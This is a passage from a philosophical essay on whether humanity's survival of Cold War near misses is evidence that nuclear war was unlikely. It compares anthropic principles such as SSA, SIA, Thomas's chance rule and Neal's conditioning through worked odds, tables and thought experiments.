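Michael Vassar has pointed out that if the anthropic shadow were strong, we should expect to see traces of earlier nuclear wars. A nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. If near misses often became wars, most people would live after at least one nuclear war, and we should expect to be among them.

In the table's dangerous world, about 95% of planets have had a nuclear war by now. If m is 1/3, 87% of the people alive today in that world have such a war in their past. Even if m is 0.1, two-thirds of them do. People without a war in their past would be the majority only if wars left fewer than about one person in twenty alive. Our own history contains no nuclear war, which counts against the dangerous world even if we count only people alive today.

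People with a war in their past would also learn something about how deadly it was. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* describes a woman who lives through a worldwide calamity and thinks she might be the last person alive. She could hardly search the whole Earth for others, and her own survival is some evidence that a large share of humanity survived. We have no such war to learn from, so we have to estimate m from models of smoke, climate and crops.

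In reply to Vassar's argument, Turchin says he thinks the number of people who can reason about anthropics matters, rather than the total population. A nuclear war would destroy the cities where most universities are, and the survivors would have more urgent concerns. He guesses that a war that halved the population could leave a tenth as many scientists, and that a war that killed a billion people would leave a tenth as many people interested in anthropics. The internet, where many of them discuss it, might no longer exist.

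If Turchin is right about the numbers, changing the class from everyone alive now to people who reason about anthropics lowers m from 0.5 to 0.1, and the odds in favour of the safe world fall from 16.7:1 to 4.9:1. This makes the shadow considerably stronger, but the safe world still has an 83% probability. Vassar's point still applies, since two-thirds of the anthropic reasoners in the dangerous world would be living after a war. The odds would fall to 2:1 only if a war left about one anthropic reasoner in a hundred.

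Some considerations favour Turchin's class. Only people who think about observation selection effects can apply a rule about them, so perhaps only they should reason as if they could have been one another. Bostrom considers this idea in a footnote without ruling it out, and wonders whether people who find themselves thinking about the subject unusually often could take that as private evidence for the idea.

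The evidence is that no nuclear war has happened, and a farmer in a ruined country would know about a war without knowing any anthropics. If the class includes the farmer, your interest in anthropics becomes another piece of evidence. Among people on peaceful planets, that interest is as common in the safe world as in the dangerous one, so it cancels out and the odds are 16.7:1 again. The lower figure comes entirely from using the interest to define the class instead of treating it as evidence.

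Narrowing the class by who would survive also leads to strange results. For example, if one family has run a shop in the middle of Washington since 1945 and another has run one in rural New Zealand, the first would have died in almost any nuclear war and the second would probably have lived. If each uses a class of people in its own position, m is close to 0 for the first family and close to 1 for the second. With many planets, the shopkeeper in Washington should put the odds for the safe world at 1.7:1 and the shopkeeper in New Zealand should put them at 28.9:1, although both have read the same books about the ten near misses. If the two shared everything they know about the Cold War, it would be hard to name any fact about the danger that only one of them had, yet some people accept the different odds and say that the New Zealander has better evidence.

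## Approaches that use neither assumption

Under SSA, the odds for the safe world can be 1.7:1 or 28.9:1, depending on the reference class and on how many planets share our danger. Under SIA they are always 28.9:1, but SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite. Some writers have therefore tried to do without either assumption. Most of them also arrive at 28.9:1, though each approach has a different drawback.

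### Matching belief to chance

Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill assumes that people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to the known chances. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, had already worked out which situations count as ordinary.

Suppose that a fair coin decides how many people will exist, ten on heads and a hundred on tails, and that Jacob is one of them in either case. You can't consistently give heads a probability of one half both before you know who you are and after you learn that you are Jacob, though each sounds reasonable on its own. You are one of ten people on heads and one of a hundred on tails, so finding that you are Jacob is ten times as probable on heads. If you give heads one half before you learn your name, you must give it 10/11 afterwards, and if you give it one half afterwards, you must have given it 1/11 before.

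SSA gives Jacob 10/11, while Thomas gives him one half because everyone who has ever reasoned about a coin knew who they were. Thomas would "let the chips fall where they may" on what someone in total ignorance should believe. SIA also takes Jacob from 1/11 to one half, but only by treating his existence as evidence of exactly the right strength, and Thomas sees no independent reason for it to have that strength. He argues that if you need no evidence to be sure you exist, your existence may have no weight as evidence.

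His rule applies when you know E, a true description of the world that avoids words like "I" and "now", and the rest of what you know fits exactly one person at one time in every possible world where E is true. Your degree of belief in any other description that avoids such words should then equal its chance given E.

In the running example, a coin toss in 1945 decided whether the world would be safe or dangerous. E covers the toss, the ten near misses and the eighty years without war. Given E, the chance that the toss made the world safe is 96.7%, or odds of 28.9:1. If what you know about yourself fits one person in each history with this record, you should have the same confidence that the world is safe. The people who lived earlier or will live later don't affect the calculation.

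Thomas avoids words like "I" because they can make a speaker certain of a statement whatever its chance of being true. For example, Suzy is about to toss a fair coin, and she gives the name Topper to whichever side will land face up. She is certain that Topper will come up, although Topper is either heads or tails and each has a chance of one half. Her certainty comes from how she chose the name and is no guide to the chances. Anyone who says "My world has escaped nuclear war" can be certain in a similar way if a war would leave nobody to say it. "There was no nuclear war on Earth between 1945 and 2025" is an ordinary statement about the world, and its chance was 82% or 4.7%.

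In reality no coin was tossed, and the starting odds of 1:1 are a judgement about how plausible each world is. Thomas thinks such judgements usually come from people who already take for granted who and when they are. If 1:1 is a judgement of that kind, the answer is again 28.9:1. If it is the judgement of someone who doesn't know which century they live in, the doomsday shift applies again. But nobody has much idea what would seem plausible to such a person.

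*Two-dimensional de se Chance Deference* (Gallow 2023) defends another principle for matching belief to chance, meant to handle cases like Topper and cases in which people have lost track of the time. Thomas regards Gallow's view as similar to his own.

Thomas admits that the main difficulty for his rule is duplicates. In a large enough universe, someone far away may have a life and surroundings that you can't tell apart from your own, so your evidence no longer fits only one person. Under his rule, you should then favour worlds in proportion to the number of copies of you they contain. Thomas imagines a long future made up of a million distant groups, each a duplicate of the 100 billion people who would exist if humanity died out early. You should then be almost certain of the long future, however far you can see with telescopes. Thomas accepts this, although it is close to what the presumptuous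 philosopher believes. It causes no problem in the nuclear case, because people with our evidence are 28.9 times as common in the safe world anyway.

Another challenge is to the claim that someone who might be either Jack or Jill should think the two equally likely. Thomas derives this from his chance principle, but many philosophers simply assume that you should spread your belief evenly over the people you might be. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, point out that this assumption invites scepticism, above all because of Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance out of scattered matter, with false memories. If most of the beings with your experiences are Boltzmann brains, spreading your belief evenly implies that you are probably one too. But they find that spreading it unevenly creates problems for the principle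 that beliefs should match chances.

To restore the anthropic shadow, an uneven spread would also have to vary with how dangerous the Earth is, which would be strange because Jack and Jill both exist in either case. If you thought you were probably Jack however dangerous the Earth is, learning that you are Jack would give you no evidence about the danger. You would have to think you were 17.4 times as likely to be Jack if the Earth is dangerous as if it is not, for instance 87% against 5%.

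### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, regards both SSA and SIA as ad hoc. He proposes that you use everything you know, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, except indexical information (the fact that a particular person is you). Your evidence is then that someone with exactly your memories exists.

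One of his examples shows why the trivial memories matter. An experimenter recruits between one and twenty people, and each tosses a coin three times in a separate room. You get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence were only that somebody got this sequence, its probability would be 12.5% with one subject and 93% with twenty, so it would favour twenty by a factor of 7.4. That can't be right, because the tosses give you no information about the number of subjects. You were, however, twenty times as likely to be recruited if the experimenter wanted twenty people rather than one.

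Your full evidence also includes your age, hair colour, and taste in music and food. The chance that any particular subject has all these characteristics and got that sequence is tiny, so the chance that at least one of twenty subjects does is almost exactly twenty times as large. Conditioning on the full evidence therefore gives the right factor without specifying which subject you are.

The same thing happens with nuclear war if there are a million planets like ours. In both worlds, somebody almost certainly remembers ten near misses and no war, so that fact alone leaves the odds at 1:1. But planets with this record are 28.9 times as common in the safe world. Someone with exactly your memories is therefore 28.9 times as likely to exist there, as long as such a person is very unlikely to exist in either world. Neal's rule then agrees with SIA and needs no reference class.

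Neal also gives a case in which existence is plainly evidence. A sailor visits two ports, and in each a woman wants to have his child. He tosses a coin and has one child if it lands heads, or two, one with each woman, if it lands tails. On heads, the mother will be the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has never read. You are his child and don't know whether you have a half-sibling. Your mother had a one in two chance of having his child on heads and was certain to on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. She would reach the same answer, and she would have existed even if you had never been born, just as Jill would have existed whatever happened on Earth.

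The agreement with SIA does not hold in a very large universe. The table is based on the assumptions that copies of you arise independently and that their expected number is 28.9 times as large in the safe world.

| Expected number of people with your exact memories, dangerous world | Chance that at least one exists, dangerous world | Same chance, safe world | Odds for the safe world |
|---|---|---|---|
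| 0.001 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 28.5:1 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 25% | 25.2:1 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 94% | 9.9:1 |
| 1 | 63% | 100% | 1.6:1 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 1:1 |

If the universe is big enough to contain someone like you in either world, Neal's rule gives a complete anthropic shadow, as does the method that Armstrong abandoned. It also makes every other observation worthless as evidence, as does the narrowest reference class, which Bostrom ruled out. Neal therefore applies the rule only to universes that probably don't contain two people with exactly the same memories, and warns against trusting thought experiments that rest on fantastic assumptions. This defence seems unsatisfactory to me, because many cosmologists take an infinite universe seriously, and what we learn from the Cold War should not depend on whether they are right.

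The rule also gives odd results for anyone with few memories. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

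*Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, an online post, considers a version in which Beauty is an AI that receives only random bits after waking. The post finds that the AI's probability for heads falls after the first bit, whichever bit it is. Under Neal's rule, heads has a probability of 1/2 before any bits arrive, because the AI was certain to wake in this state however the coin landed. The chance that some awakening begins with a 0 is 1/2 on heads and 3/4 on tails, so a first bit of 0 lowers the probability of heads to 2/5. A first bit of 1 has the same effect. The AI can therefore know on waking that its probability for heads will fall to 2/5, but under the rule it can't lower it until a random bit arrives.

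As more bits arrive, the AI's probability for heads settles at 1/3, the answer Neal defends for Beauty herself. This predictable shift conflicts with the Reflection Principle, under which you should already hold any belief you know you will reach by learning more. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2016) makes a similar objection to a related rule, under which Beauty also ignores her evidence about who and when she is. The objection matters little in practice for humans, because nobody who wonders about the Cold War has as few memories as the AI.

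### Adding a random draw

Under Neal's rule, your own existence can be strong evidence that life is common. Brendon Brewer, Geraint Lewis and Jesse Goodman give an example in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. Alice has spent her whole life in a jail cell and has no idea how easily life arises, so she spreads her belief about it evenly over orders of magnitude. Under Neal's rule, her existence makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

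They avoid this result with what they call full indexical conditioning, which multiplies the probability Neal uses, that someone exactly like you exists, by the probability that a random draw from everyone in the reference class would pick that person, as under SSA. A world with more people is more likely to contain someone like you, but each person in it is less likely to be drawn, so population size cancels out. Alice learns only that the chance of life isn't so low that probably nobody would exist anywhere.

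Neal had rejected this idea because he thought it required each person to have a unique "essence" beyond their memories, and to know which one was theirs. Brewer and his co-authors answer that the draw need not be a real event. They imagine a professor who writes a program that makes inferences from its user's memories. The professor can't predict which of the world's observers will use it, so the program has to treat them all as equally likely to be its user.

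Their paper doesn't discuss nuclear war, but its method applies directly to the running example. On a single planet with the same future in both worlds, the draw is equally likely to pick you in either world, so the odds are 28.9:1. If many planets share the same unknown w, the results match SSA's, including 4.6:1 when ten times as many people live after the danger as before it. The doomsday argument also still holds under this method, which Brewer and his co-authors accept.

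*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* claims to solve SSA's worst problem, the choice of reference class, by arguing that the class doesn't matter as long as it is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice knows that she was born in Wales but knows nothing about the populations of countries. If the class is everyone in Britain, her evidence favours theories on which the Welsh are a large share of the British. If the class is the whole world, it favours theories on which the Welsh are a large share of humanity. That share is the Welsh share of the British multiplied by the British share of humanity. The larger class adds a factor but leaves the first one unchanged, so Alice's conclusions about Wales within Britain stay the same.

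This has a limit in the nuclear case. The share of all people who have our record equals the share of people alive after the danger who have it, multiplied by the fraction of all people who live after the danger. That fraction depends on w, because a dangerous world has fewer survivors. According to an appendix to the paper, an added factor drops out only if your beliefs about it are independent of your beliefs about the quantity you want to know, and here they are not. The table covers a hypothetical case with many planets that share the same w and ten times as many people after the danger as before it.

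| Reference class | Odds for the safe world |
|---|---|
| People who live after the danger | 1.7:1 |
| Everyone who ever lives on planets like ours | 4.6:1 |
| The same, plus 100 units of people elsewhere for every planet like ours | 26.9:1 |
| The same, plus 1,000 units of people elsewhere for every planet like ours | 28.7:1 |

Finnveden had in mind the people elsewhere, whose numbers don't depend on w. As they come to make up almost all of the class, the odds level off at 28.9:1, so the claim is true of such a class. But a class can be very large without being made up almost entirely of these people, and nobody knows whether so many of them exist.

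The paper is more helpful on the choice between the joint and conditional likelihoods. Life seems to have arisen within about half a billion years of the Earth's formation, and researchers had used different formulas for how strongly this suggests that life arises easily. Brewer's own 2008 formula took as given that observers exist and that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, while Kipping's 2020 formula took as given only that observers exist. The new framework contains both formulas, along with a factor for the chance that anybody exists at all. Neither formula was wrong, because they differed only in which facts they treated as known.

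The same is true of nuclear war on a single planet. Someone whose starting odds already account for survival may use the conditional likelihood ratio of 1.66:1, but those starting odds should then be 17.4:1. The anthropic shadow comes from combining 1.66:1 with starting odds of 1:1, which are the odds before considering survival.

This method does not require the members of the class to be conscious. Brewer and his co-authors say it would work equally well for inferring the properties of rocks from a single rock. Burock extends the point to all reasoning about selection effects. He replaces the people in the standard examples with balls or marbles and finds that the difficulties remain, because they come from not knowing how a sample was selected.

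Burock illustrates this with wolves. If a forest holds one pack, of either five wolves or ten, and someone is certain to show you a wolf, you learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing it. If both packs live in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, it probably belongs to the larger one. He doesn't apply this to nuclear war, but his first example needs only a small change to fit. Suppose the forest is either one that nearly always has wolves or one that usually has none, and nobody has promised to show you a wolf. Seeing one then favours the first forest, just as finding the Earth inhabited in 2025 favours the safe world. To avoid that conclusion, you would need to be assured of seeing a wolf in either forest.

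### Plans made before the danger

Another way to avoid both assumptions is to ask what you would have planned before the danger began. The woman who was twenty in 1945 could lose money on a ticket because she later abandoned such a plan. Suppose that in 1945 she also seals a forecast in an envelope, which people will open in 2025 only if there have been ten near misses and no war. The forecast gives the chance that the next near miss will become a war. Her penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, and she wants a good score whether or not she is alive to see it.

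Of every 29.9 histories in which people open the envelope, 28.9 are safe, so her best forecast is 2.9%. Someone who takes survival for granted would forecast 12.5%. If she expected to take survival for granted in old age, she would want to commit herself in 1945 to the 2.9% forecast.

A more general argument doesn't depend on forecasts. It compares the real world with a game that is identical except that anyone who would have died in a war becomes a ghost that can do nothing, and being a ghost is exactly as bad as being dead. Every plan has the same value in both, so the best plan must also be the same. Nobody disappears in the game with ghosts, so there is no selection effect, and the best plan is to update on the record in the ordinary way. That must be the best plan in the real world too.

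This shows only how to act, so an opponent could follow the plan and still believe the world is more dangerous. But that belief would be of little use in deciding what to do about nuclear weapons, because it should never affect a forecast, a bet or a policy.

The argument's defenders concede that it requires someone who existed before the danger and could have decided in advance how to reason about it. Most people alive today were born after the Cuban missile crisis, so they never had that chance. Suppose each person counts survival as evidence only from the year of their birth. In the running example, the woman who was alive in 1945 reaches odds of 28.9:1 in 2025. Her son, born in 1985, reaches 6.9:1, and her granddaughter, born in 2005, reaches 3.4:1.

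All three can read the same books and talk to one another, and the younger two have no information that the grandmother lacks. I think they should adopt her answer. The planning argument doesn't require this, because neither ever made a plan that they would be breaking. To rule out different answers for different generations, they need a principle like Thomas's or Neal's, or the thought that the danger can hardly have changed just because they were born.

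Some people defend the shadow as a claim about strategy. In a game of Russian roulette where you don't know how many bullets are in the gun, you choose before each round whether to continue. If the first round is worth playing, you never stop, because survival can only make the next round look better, and if it isn't, you never start. What you learn from surviving therefore never changes your choice, so a player who ceases to exist when the game ends loses nothing by ignoring that evidence.

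That is correct for this game, but you can learn from new information even if it never changes your choice. After a hundred empty shots, you should be more confident that the next one will be empty, even if you were going to take it anyway.

The information also becomes useful when someone makes you play rounds you would have refused, and nobody asked most people whether they wanted to live with nuclear weapons. In the running example, the average chance that a near miss becomes a war is 16% before anyone has seen the record and 2.9% after ten near misses without a war. Suppose a government could remove the danger from the next near miss by a costly reform that is worthwhile only if the chance of war is above 5%. It should have made the reform in 1945, but if it didn't, this danger alone would not justify the reform in 2025. A government that refused to learn from survival would still put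 the chance at 12.5% and make the reform.
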